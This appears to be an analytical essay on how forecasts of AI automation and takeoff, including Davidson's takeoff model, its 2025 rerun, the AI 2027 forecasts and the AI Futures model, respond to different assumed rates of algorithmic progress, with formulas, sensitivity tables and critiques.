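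Repeating the analysis is best when the data allow it. Otherwise, forecasters can compare different methods and widen the interval by judgement, as Ho and Scher did. The transfer multiplier in the Direct Approach makes this adjustment more explicit by separating uncertainty about the measurement from uncertainty about whether it applies.

However, a range for the rate cannot cover doubts about the whole framework. Hadshar found that the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, far above their own median of 3.75%. Some of the difference comes from the demanding definition of transformative AI used for the 3.75% forecast, but much of the rest is probably disagreement with the model. Forecasters who share that disagreement should also give weight to other models. Cotra took a small step in that direction by allowing a 10% chance that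 all her anchors were too low.

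## How do economic simulations of takeoff respond to a faster rate?

Economic simulations of takeoff calculate the rate of algorithmic progress year by year from the amount of research that people and AI systems do, whereas a forecaster who draws the rate from a distribution takes it as given. Starting such a simulation at a faster rate brings full automation forward by less than the formula T = D / (h + a) implies, because the simulated rate would have risen later anyway. Takeoff speeds up modestly if algorithms improved faster because developers put much more into research, but it speeds up a lot if each unit of research achieved more than forecasters thought.

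### How Davidson's model works

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of Tom Davidson's model is three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute, and the results of one time step determine the resources available in the next.

For software, the loop has four steps:

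1. Research raises software efficiency.
2. Better software, together with better chips and more spending, raises the effective compute of the largest training run.
3. That effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can perform.
4. AI that performs research tasks adds to research input, which leads back to the first step.

Leaving out some refinements, the growth equation for software is

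(1/S) × dS/dt = r × R/Q

S is software efficiency, R is research input per year, and Q is cumulative research input. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. It equals R/Q, the growth rate of cumulative research input, multiplied by r, the returns to software R&D.

Davidson sets r at 1.25, based on historical data and what he calls a shaky estimate of how fast research spending has grown. At that value, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.74 (2^(1/1.25)) times as much research as the previous one. Efficiency therefore grows at a steady percentage rate only if research input keeps growing.

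In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumes that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.3x a year, before AI helps much. He followed Cotra in choosing a slow rate, although most measurements in specific domains suggested a doubling every one to two years. He estimates that assuming a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

#### What automation adds

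Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks. Human researchers can then focus on the other half and do twice as much of each task, so research input at least doubles if AI keeps pace on its half. If developers run many more AI systems than there were human researchers, input rises further until the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck.

If x is the share of tasks that AI has automated, Davidson's central assumptions put the multiplier on research input between

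1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies research input by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. These are the immediate effects, and later gains are smaller because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner. Software research also needs computing power for experiments, which the model treats as a separate input that can hold back progress.

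Investment follows a preset path. When AI can automate about 6% of economic tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its potential, and spending on training and research grows faster until it reaches various limits.

#### Crossing the gap

Davidson's central estimate is that effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), between 20% and 100% automation, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. He estimates about 5 OOMs from comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, and about 2 from comparing brain sizes and abilities in humans and other animals.

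In a simple version of the model without AI automation, effective compute grows about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and takeoff lasts eight years. The full model adds more obstacles to investment, which lengthen takeoff to 12 years, but AI automation then shortens it to five. Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation gives a median takeoff of about three years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, assuming full automation by 2100.

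Algorithmic progress speeds up greatly during these simulations. The median efficiency doubling time falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 1.2 years with two years left and 0.2 years with one year left. Anson Ho's guess of 10x a year for 2026 is a doubling every 0.3 years, which the simulations typically reach only in the last two years. The comparison shows how slow Davidson's starting rate was, but it doesn't mean full automation is less than two years away. In the simulations, most of that speed comes from AI doing research, while Ho's figure describes recent progress, in which people still did much of the work.

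### Rerunning the model with faster growth

In 2025, another forecaster reran Davidson's model using newer data from Epoch AI. Training compute was growing about 4x to 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, so effective compute was growing about 12x a year, compared with the 2.5x implied by Davidson's original settings. The forecaster described this as growth about five times as fast, but that is the ratio of the yearly growth factors. Measured in OOMs per year, growth was 2.7 times as fast.

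The rerun also lowered the compute requirement, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| Change to Davidson's settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 comes from a single run with Davidson's preferred settings. His Monte Carlo simulation, which samples the requirement and other inputs, had a median of 2043.

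#### How much of the shift came from faster growth?

Summaries of the rerun often leave out the lower requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, attributes the earlier dates to compute and algorithms improving faster than Davidson expected. In a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, Alexander similarly describes the rerun as using Epoch AI's numbers.

Faster growth accounts for less than half of the roughly 11-year shift. It brings the date forward by about five years if applied before the lower requirement, but by only about three if applied after it. The lower requirement accounts for the remaining six to eight years.

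Faster algorithmic progress accounts for an even smaller part. Raising efficiency growth from about 1.3x to 3x a year adds 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, about half of the total increase in growth. If compute and algorithms each moved the date in proportion to their share of that increase, algorithms would account for only two or three of the 11 years.

This fits Davidson's own tests. When he lowered the median requirement by about 5 OOMs and changed nothing else, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

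#### Why faster growth moved the date so little

GPT-4's training compute is roughly 11 OOMs below a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. Closing that gap would take about 28 years at the slower growth rate and 10 at the faster one. This calculation implies that faster growth should bring the date forward by more than 17 years, but in the simulation it did so by about five.

Most of the difference arises because the rate in the original simulation doesn't stay at 2.5x a year. The simulation reaches 20% automation in 2036, then covers the remaining four or so orders of magnitude in four years, as investment rises and AI does more of the research. This final stage is fast even when the simulation starts slowly, so a higher starting rate mainly shortens the years before it. Limits on spending also prevent compute from growing at its recent pace indefinitely.

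Takeoff shortened from about four years to two or three with both changes. The loop therefore makes the arrival date less sensitive to the starting rate, so a forecaster who doubts the loop should expect the starting rate to affect that date more.

#### The lower requirement also depends on the rate

In the rerun, the new requirement was based on the assumptions that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and that their effective compute was about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2022 algorithms. Davidson's central estimates imply a gap of about 6 OOMs of effective compute between 1% and 100% automation. Starting from 2.5% leaves about 5.3 OOMs, which gives the requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP.

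The estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP already includes algorithmic progress of 3x a year since 2022. If progress had actually been 10x a year, two and a half years of it would have made the effective compute of the 2024 systems 20 times higher than estimated. The requirement would also be 20 times higher, because the method measures it from those systems, so the gap would still be 5.3 OOMs.

This avoids a problem with defining the requirement in terms of old algorithms, where a higher estimate of past progress also shrinks the remaining gap. In the rerun, a faster rate affects only how quickly developers close the 5.3-OOM gap. With compute growing 4x a year and no help from AI, that would take 5.9 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 2x a year, 4.9 years at 3x, 3.3 at 10x and 2.3 at 50x.

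Counted from the end of 2024, the 3x figure gives a date in late 2029, about a year later than the full simulation. Feedback from AI research therefore changes this date only slightly. The assumption that AI could automate 2.5% of research tasks matters more, and it's much harder to check than a growth rate. The evidence for it in the rerun comes from METR's tests of AI on research engineering and from interviews with AI researchers, but neither measures the share of research work that AI can automate.

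#### The scenarios behind the 2030 date

The widely quoted date of 2030 is the mean of several scenarios:

| Scenario | AI research automated in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Algorithmic progress | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOMs | About 3x a year | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOMs | 3x a year, slowing to 2.25x | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOMs | 1.5x a year | 2035 |

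These scenarios vary the growth of compute as well, so their nine-year range doesn't measure sensitivity to algorithmic progress. They also come from spreadsheets with growth rates set by hand, not from the full simulation. AI's contribution to research enters only in roughly the last year before full automation.

None of the scenarios uses a rate of algorithmic progress above 3x a year. According to the rerun, if reasoning models have raised the rate to 10x a year, the future may look more like the aggressive scenario. But that scenario also assumes a smaller gap and more capable AI in 2024, neither of which follows from a faster rate.

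### Faster inputs or higher returns?

In Davidson's model, there is no single setting for the rate of algorithmic progress. To make efficiency grow 3x a year, a modeller has to assume either that research input grew faster or that research was more productive. The rerun kept r at 1.25 and raised the growth of research input to 2.4x a year:

2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

But research input growing 1.25x a year would fit the same past efficiency growth if r were 5, since 1.25^5 is also about 3. That is close to Davidson's original assumption that human research input grows 20% to 25% a year. Past efficiency growth alone can't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications once AI multiplies research input.

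A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose that human research input grows by a factor g each year, and that AI suddenly multiplies total research input by m. After t years, efficiency will have risen by a factor of

(1 + m × (g^t − 1))^r

If m is 1, this reduces to g^(rt), or about 3^t for each combination below. The table shows how long it takes to cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude if training compute also grows 4x a year.

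| Returns (r) | Growth of human research input | Years without AI help | Years with 5x research input | Years with 10x research input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.4x a year | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 | 1.55x a year | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.25x a year | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

All three combinations imply the same past progress, and the same future progress if AI doesn't help with research. With ten times as much research input, takeoff lasts twice as long at r = 1.25 as at r = 5. When returns are low, the extra research quickly runs into harder problems. At r = 5, each doubling of efficiency takes only 15% more research than the last, so developers keep more of the speedup.

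The calculation is too simple to predict how long takeoff will last. It holds the AI multiplier constant, although the multiplier would rise during takeoff, and it ignores the shortage of computing power for experiments. Letting the multiplier rise with efficiency would probably widen the difference, because better software would also provide more AI researchers.

Davidson's sensitivity analysis supports the same point. The returns to software research are the fourth most important parameter for takeoff speed, after the compute requirement, the size of the gap, and the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel. The growth of human research input isn't among the seven he lists. The rerun therefore matched the faster data by changing only the less important of these two parameters.

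#### Which explanation fits better?

The rerun's choice is reasonable for growth of 3x a year. Its input growth almost exactly matches Tadepalli's estimate that staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4x a year since late 2022. But research input also includes computing power and depends on how good the researchers are.

The choice becomes harder to defend at higher rates. Keeping r at 1.25 would require research input to grow 6.3x a year to explain efficiency growth of 10x, and 23x a year to explain 50x. Nothing suggests that the number of researchers has grown that fast. If input grew 2.4x a year instead, the implied values of r would be:

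- 0.8 if efficiency grew 2x a year
- 2.6 if it grew 10x
- 4.5 if it grew 50x

A modeller who accepts a rate near the top of the working range therefore has to raise r or attribute much of the progress to something other than research, such as larger training runs. Increasing research input until the model matches the data would hide the problem.

The two explanations also differ in what happens if hiring slows before AI can replace researchers. The number of researchers can't grow 2.4x a year for long, since it would increase more than 6,000-fold in a decade. If growth in research input fell to 1.25x a year, efficiency growth would eventually drop to 1.3x a year with r at 1.25, but stay at 3x with r at 5. The rerun avoided this slowdown by applying growth of 2.4x a year both before and after the world wakes up to AI. Assuming lower returns therefore makes takeoff slower and can also make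 a distant arrival date later.

### Letting investment respond

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand, which he lists as a limitation of his model. Companies in the simulation don't decide how much to spend by comparing costs with expected profits. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates investment within the model. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with a model of automation and the wider economy, and it includes adjustment costs that make it expensive to expand investment very suddenly.

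*GATE* models algorithmic progress much as Davidson does, so a user who wants to simulate faster progress also has to choose between increasing research input and increasing the returns to research.

More productive research could also lead companies to spend more on compute, because cheaper progress towards valuable AI should usually make investment more attractive. The extra spending would bring the date forward further, though perhaps only modestly. In the earlier example of an 8-OOM gap, raising efficiency growth from 3x to 10x a year shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.1 years. If the faster progress also led developers to increase compute 5x a year instead of 3.6x, the wait would fall to 4.7 years.

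*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Epoch AI's model gives AGI in 2034 with its median settings. Davidson's model gives the same date with faster growth and the old requirement, but the agreement is weak evidence for either date because both models take their compute requirements from the biological-anchors approach. An error in that approach would affect both dates.

### Does the model make takeoff too fast?

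Davidson's model has no delay between finding a better algorithm and using it in a trained system, and this omission matters more as the rate rises. When efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, ignoring a three-month training run makes little difference. When it doubles every 0.2 years, as in the last year of the median simulation, a system that takes three months to train is more than one doubling out of date when it is finished. The loop would therefore run more slowly during that year than the simulation shows.

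In his overall judgement, Davidson makes takeoff about 30% longer to allow for the missing delays and other practical obstacles, such as collecting data. But he also gives about ten percentage points more probability to a takeoff of less than a year, mainly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly. These adjustments roughly offset each other at the median, which stays at three years, but they widen the range. A 30% adjustment may be too small for simulations with very fast progress, since a delay of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short takeoff.

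Historical evidence from games also suggests a slower takeoff. The research group AI Impacts found that AI took decades to pass through the human range in chess, Go and draughts. Human work is far more varied than any board game, so AI might need more than a few years to pass through most of the range of human work.

In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson offers several possible answers to this objection. Much of the work on games used older methods that improved more slowly than machine learning, investment grew more slowly, and AI wasn't speeding up its own development. The relevant range may also be narrower, because takeoff concerns people who are paid for their work, while the historical range in games includes amateurs. But he accepts that the gap could be at the high end of his estimates, which would make takeoff slower.

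His answers explain why progress could be faster than it was in games, but they don't show how large the gap is. A higher estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show that either, and may imply a larger gap. Davidson estimated the gap at about 5 OOMs by guessing that AI would need two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. If algorithms also improved tenfold between those models, each such improvement was worth about 3.5 OOMs of effective compute, and the gap would be 7 OOMs. A simulation that raised the rate but kept the gap at 5 OOMs would then make takeoff look faster than the evidence supports.

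## How much do AI 2027 and its successor model depend on the rate?

In both the forecasts behind *AI 2027* and the AI Futures model that replaced them in December 2025, the rate of algorithmic progress has only a weak effect on the predicted date when AI automates coding, but a stronger effect on what happens afterwards. Both predict that date by extending a trend in what AI can do, so much of any error in the rate cancels out. Once AI does the research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each unit of research yields.

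The dates in the scenario's story depend on the rate even less. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main writers, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. That median rested on an intuition that AI mainly lacked training on long, multi-step tasks. The team produced its timelines and takeoff forecasts later and mostly used them to explain its reasoning, because rewriting the story around a new date would have taken a lot of work.

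### The progress multiplier in AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This is an AI that does the coding for AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The paper then forecasts how long it takes to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It holds training compute fixed, so all the gains come from software. It focuses on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while new chips take a long time to produce at scale.

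For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then shorten that time using a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without post-2024 AI. They guess a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but set its multiplier at only 5 because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

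If the multiplier rises at a steady percentage rate from v₀ to v₁ as the research advances, a step that would take people H years takes

H × (1/v₀ − 1/v₁) / ln(v₁/v₀)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the median estimates.

| Step | Years for people alone | Multiplier | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to AI that matches the best researchers | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 |
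| To AI vastly better than the best researchers | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 |
| To superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 |

The three steps add up to about 10 months, close to the median of about a year in the original simulation. But the 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human research, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

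#### If the baseline is wrong

The multiplier applies to the pace of human research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland measure by the years each step would take, not by yearly gains in efficiency. A new measurement of efficiency growth therefore changes their forecast only where a step requires more effective compute. They give a 30% probability that the first step does. They give 15% to the superhuman coder already having the missing skills, 25% to needing new training environments but no more compute, and 30% to an unsolved scientific problem. Faster efficiency growth wouldn't necessarily help in the other three cases.

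As an upper bound on the effect, suppose every step were a fixed gap in OOMs and the human-only times assumed efficiency growth of 3x a year. The 10-month takeoff would then last 16 months at 2x a year, 5 months at 10x and 3 months at 50x. The real sensitivity is probably much smaller. But an error in the estimated length of the first step can also affect later steps, because Kokotajlo and Lifland used that length to calculate the returns to research, r, which they needed for some of them.

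Forecasters can also count AI's help twice if measurements of recent progress already include it. Suppose efficiency now grows 10x a year, with AI making software research 1.5 times as fast, as *AI 2027* predicted for early 2026. People alone would then achieve 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6x a year. If AI later made research 5 times as fast as people alone could, progress would be 3.3 OOMs a year. A forecaster who applied that multiplier to the observed 10x would get 5 OOMs a year.

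### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, built its new model around the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. As in Davidson's model, automation feeds back into research. But the developers take the compute requirement from METR's time horizons, not from the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and the discussion below it, the calculation works as follows:

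1. The model simulates past research by people alone and uses the result to convert each AI system's release date into effective compute. This turns the trend of time horizon against date into a trend against effective compute.
2. It extends that trend to the time horizon that an automated coder would need, which gives the effective compute required.
3. As effective compute approaches this level, AI automates a growing share of coding tasks.
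4. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments researchers can run. The model multiplies this by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, to get research effort.
5. Research effort raises software efficiency, and with it effective compute, and the loop returns to the third step.

The equation for software efficiency, S, is

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

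where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. This is the same law of diminishing returns that Davidson uses, with r equal to 1/β, and the rate of algorithmic progress again has no single setting. It depends on an assumed growth rate for software efficiency in 2024, on β, and on how fast research effort grows.

The timelines model for *AI 2027* mistakenly left out the diminishing returns. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research, efficiency in that model would grow twice as fast forever. In the new model, the growth rate doubles at first but then falls back. With the developers' median β of about 0.315, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually makes efficiency about nine times higher than it would otherwise be. That is a head start of about two years if efficiency normally grows 3x a year.

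This correction accounts for part of a large change in the forecast. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one gives December 2031. The developers attribute the five years to:

- a smaller boost from AI before it fully automates coding (about two years)
- slower expected growth in compute and staff (about one year)
- counting compute for experiments as an input to research (about one year)
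- new parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons (about one year)

A better measurement of past algorithmic progress isn't on the list.

### Why the date of coding automation barely depends on the rate

The rate cancels out in the first two steps of the calculation, as it did earlier for forecasts from time horizons. It therefore affects the date only if effective compute later grows faster or slower than it has in the past, for example because AI speeds up research or investment slows.

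A reader who discussed the model with its developers summarised their published sensitivity analysis. According to this summary, the predicted arrival date of an automated coder is most sensitive to how quickly the time horizon now doubles, how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and whether later doublings get easier. The summary doesn't list the growth rate of software efficiency among the main influences.

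Whether doublings get easier matters most in the long run. If each doubling needs a fraction f of the effective compute of the one before, and the first takes d months, then n doublings take

d × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

months at a steady growth rate of effective compute. When f is less than 1, this sum has a limit, so the time horizon becomes infinite after a finite time. With a first doubling of four months and an f of 0.9, that takes 40 months.

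The table uses those numbers and an illustrative starting horizon of one hour, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Required time horizon | Months if doublings are equally hard | Months if each is 10% easier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44 | 27 |
| 3 years | 50 | 29 |
| 125 years | 72 | 34 |

These waits depend heavily on f, which the data barely constrain, but not on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms. In the original *AI 2027* forecast, Lifland gave 45% to an exponential trend, 45% to a faster, "superexponential" one, and 10% to a slower one. He now gives 90% to superexponential growth. He told Filan that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. He also thinks an AI that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one.

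Kokotajlo tested the alternative by making each doubling of the time horizon equally hard and keeping his other settings. This delayed the automated coder by five years, from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed that the time horizon doubles about every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the date moved back to 2030. Either change moves this date more than most plausible revisions to the efficiency rate could.

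### Why takeoff depends on the rate more

Once coding is automated, the model no longer uses the time-horizon trend directly. Progress then depends mainly on how quickly AI improves at research taste and how much harder new ideas become to find. In the sensitivity analysis, the time from an automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how much research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other parameters, including the 2024 growth rate of software efficiency, could stretch this period beyond six and a half years.

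The developers ask whether better research taste alone could keep progress accelerating, without more compute or further improvements in coding. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Each doubling of research speed then takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Progress accelerates (b is below 1) if m is greater than β. The median values are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, which make b about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings. In 17% of them, it is at most 0.7, the value implied by the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast.

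Revising the rate of algorithmic progress could move the median across this threshold. Suppose the median values correspond to past growth of 3x a year in efficiency and 3.6x in compute. If efficiency actually grew faster because research was more productive, β should be lower. But m should probably be lower too, because the developers estimated it from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. If effective compute doubled more times over that period, AI improved less per doubling. The table shows b with and without the adjustment to m.

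| Past efficiency growth per year | b if only β changes | b if m changes too |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3x | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10x | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 50x | 0.64 | 0.86 |

A modeller who changes only β reaches the threshold at efficiency growth of about 4x a year, while one who also changes m reaches it at about 6x. Both rates are well inside the working range of 2x to 50x. Adjusting m removes much of the effect but not all of it, because algorithms provide only part of the growth in effective compute.

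The cause of the faster progress matters even more. If efficiency grew 10x a year because developers put more effort into research, β stays at 0.315 while m still falls, and b rises to about 1.9. The same measured rate can therefore make accelerating progress more or less likely, depending on its cause. This calculation is only a rough guide to the full model, in which growing compute and better coding also speed up takeoff.

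Short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to go together in the simulations, as in Davidson's framework. Lifland gives a similar reason, which is that if automating coding takes relatively little effective compute, the later steps probably will too. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the *AI 2027* forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo is less sure about the link. He suspects a late takeoff could be extremely fast because developers would have accumulated so much compute by then.

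Both forecasters expect a faster takeoff than their model predicts. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years. He raises this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. This adjustment doesn't depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, so his final takeoff forecast is less sensitive to the rate than the model's.

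### Is the structure sound?

The most serious criticism is about the assumption that doublings of the time horizon get easier. A commenter on the December post pointed out that this assumption describes how METR's measure responds to effective compute. It doesn't show that an AI needs less effective compute to automate coding. Suppose a forecaster expected an automated coder at a certain level of effective compute, and expected the time horizon to reach one year at that same level. If the forecaster then learns that the horizon will reach one year much sooner, the measure may just have become easier to raise. The commenter concluded that the model's dates should be somewhat later.

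The developers replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do the work of a coder, which is why they use the horizon to set the requirement. They also include an optional setting that adds a gap in effective compute after an AI reaches the required horizon.

Their reply is convincing if a one-year horizon means that an AI can take over a year-long project from a person, but nobody has tested whether it does. Another commenter noted that it's unclear what a three-year horizon means, since longer projects also involve more detail and more feedback from managers. The criticism is strongest for the superexponential settings, because they depend most on horizons far beyond any METR has measured.

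One commenter raised a different objection, that effective compute shouldn't be on the horizontal axis at all. They argued that a straight line against calendar time would be a better guide until AI massively speeds up research or investment collapses. Their example was semiconductors, where the historical trend was slightly straighter when plotted against the date than against cumulative investment. If the commenter is right, the efficiency rate is irrelevant to the date of coding automation.

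One reply asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't alter a trend somewhat if a massive change would break it. Another cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The difference was small because production usually grew exponentially. The two methods give different forecasts only when growth in inputs changes, which the developers expect within a few years.

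Research taste is also hard to model. The developers treat it as an ability that improves with effective compute, but one commenter argued that researchers acquire it by running experiments and that it becomes outdated as the field changes. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments would also slow improvements in taste, and the model's value of m would be too high for a takeoff with fixed hardware.

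### How the dates moved in 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The main causes were METR's revised measurements and new results for several AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters had assumed the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo's change alone would shorten the remaining wait by about a quarter if the trend stayed exponential. He also cut the time horizon an automated coder needs to reach at an 80% success rate from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new pace.

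Neither forecaster cited a new estimate of algorithmic efficiency. A faster horizon trend could come from faster algorithmic progress, more spending on training, or doublings getting easier, and the model gives nearly the same date for an automated coder in each case.

#### The August update

In August, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, and said its timelines had shortened slightly. It now gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The group concedes much of the criticism of its earlier approach, listing the uncertain meaning of long horizons and the disagreement over superexponential growth as "huge weaknesses".

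A simple version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028. The calculation doesn't use the rate of algorithmic progress.

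But today's uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April, which may well be too high. With the other two estimates unchanged, the wait would be 33 months at 1.2x and 13 months at 4x.

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company as a function of capability. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and all three use the same simulated growth in effective compute. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but Lifland had seen the output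 of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

The update also fixed an error in the baseline. The developers had calibrated the model as if people alone were producing today's rate of progress, but they now think AI is already speeding up research noticeably. The model had used the slower human-only rate to calculate how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon requires, but the faster actual rate to calculate how long that growth would take. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, of which people alone would have produced 1. Each doubling takes 0.4 OOMs, but the old calibration would have put it at 0.33, so seven more doublings would seem to take 23 months instead of 28.

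The model now also simulates the training delay that Davidson's model leaves out, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland now assumes that AI's research taste will improve slightly faster, based on early results from an unpublished test of that skill.

The forecasters still disagree. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forum version of the post, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was less than two and a half years away, yet his forecast and Lifland's hadn't moved closer together. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought it was overconfident and lowered these to 60% and 80%.

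All these dates now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they don't allow for governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. The late end of the forecasts is especially uncertain. In a comment on its blog, the AI Futures Project says growth in compute and research staff slows in later years, so if progress is slower than expected, the remaining uncertainty spreads over a longer period.

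## What if algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute?

Most timeline models add growth in efficiency to growth in training compute as if they were independent. If they are linked, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, which can delay arrival by more than a decade. For example, with a gap of 8 OOMs, efficiency growing 10x a year, and compute growth falling from 3.6x to 1.3x a year, the wait is about 7 years if algorithms keep improving at their old pace, but about 25 years if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. The evidence supports some link, though probably one weaker than proportional.

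### Two possible links

Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that they improve efficiency more when developers use more compute. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as older designs at the scale of 2018, and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if no algorithms improved in between, a study that used the older designs as its baseline would find another tenfold gain, or about 1.4x a year, entirely from training bigger models.

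Research also needs compute for experiments. Developers have to check that a new method works on large models before they risk an expensive training run on it. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, quotes a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If compute grows more slowly, researchers can't scale up their tests as quickly, and discoveries may slow down.

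The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022 may involve both links. Until then, developers followed a rule that gave large models too little training data for their size. Byrnes suggests that the mistake went unnoticed for years partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it took many large, expensive runs.

### What the LSTM experiments found

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They replaced newer components of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

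Most of the components mattered little. Newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate during training improved efficiency by less than 5%, and even the best single changes improved it by less than 2x. The gains also didn't multiply. Judging by their separate effects, reversing four improvements together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.4, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.3. Even with other innovations from the literature, the total gain was less than 100x.

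The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language models before the Transformer. They trained both at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶.

The advantage grows because the Transformer's errors fall faster as compute rises. For each design, the researchers fitted the curve

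loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text, 1.9 is the lowest loss any model could reach on that text, C is training compute and A is a constant. In the revised version of the paper, α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows as

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is now the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

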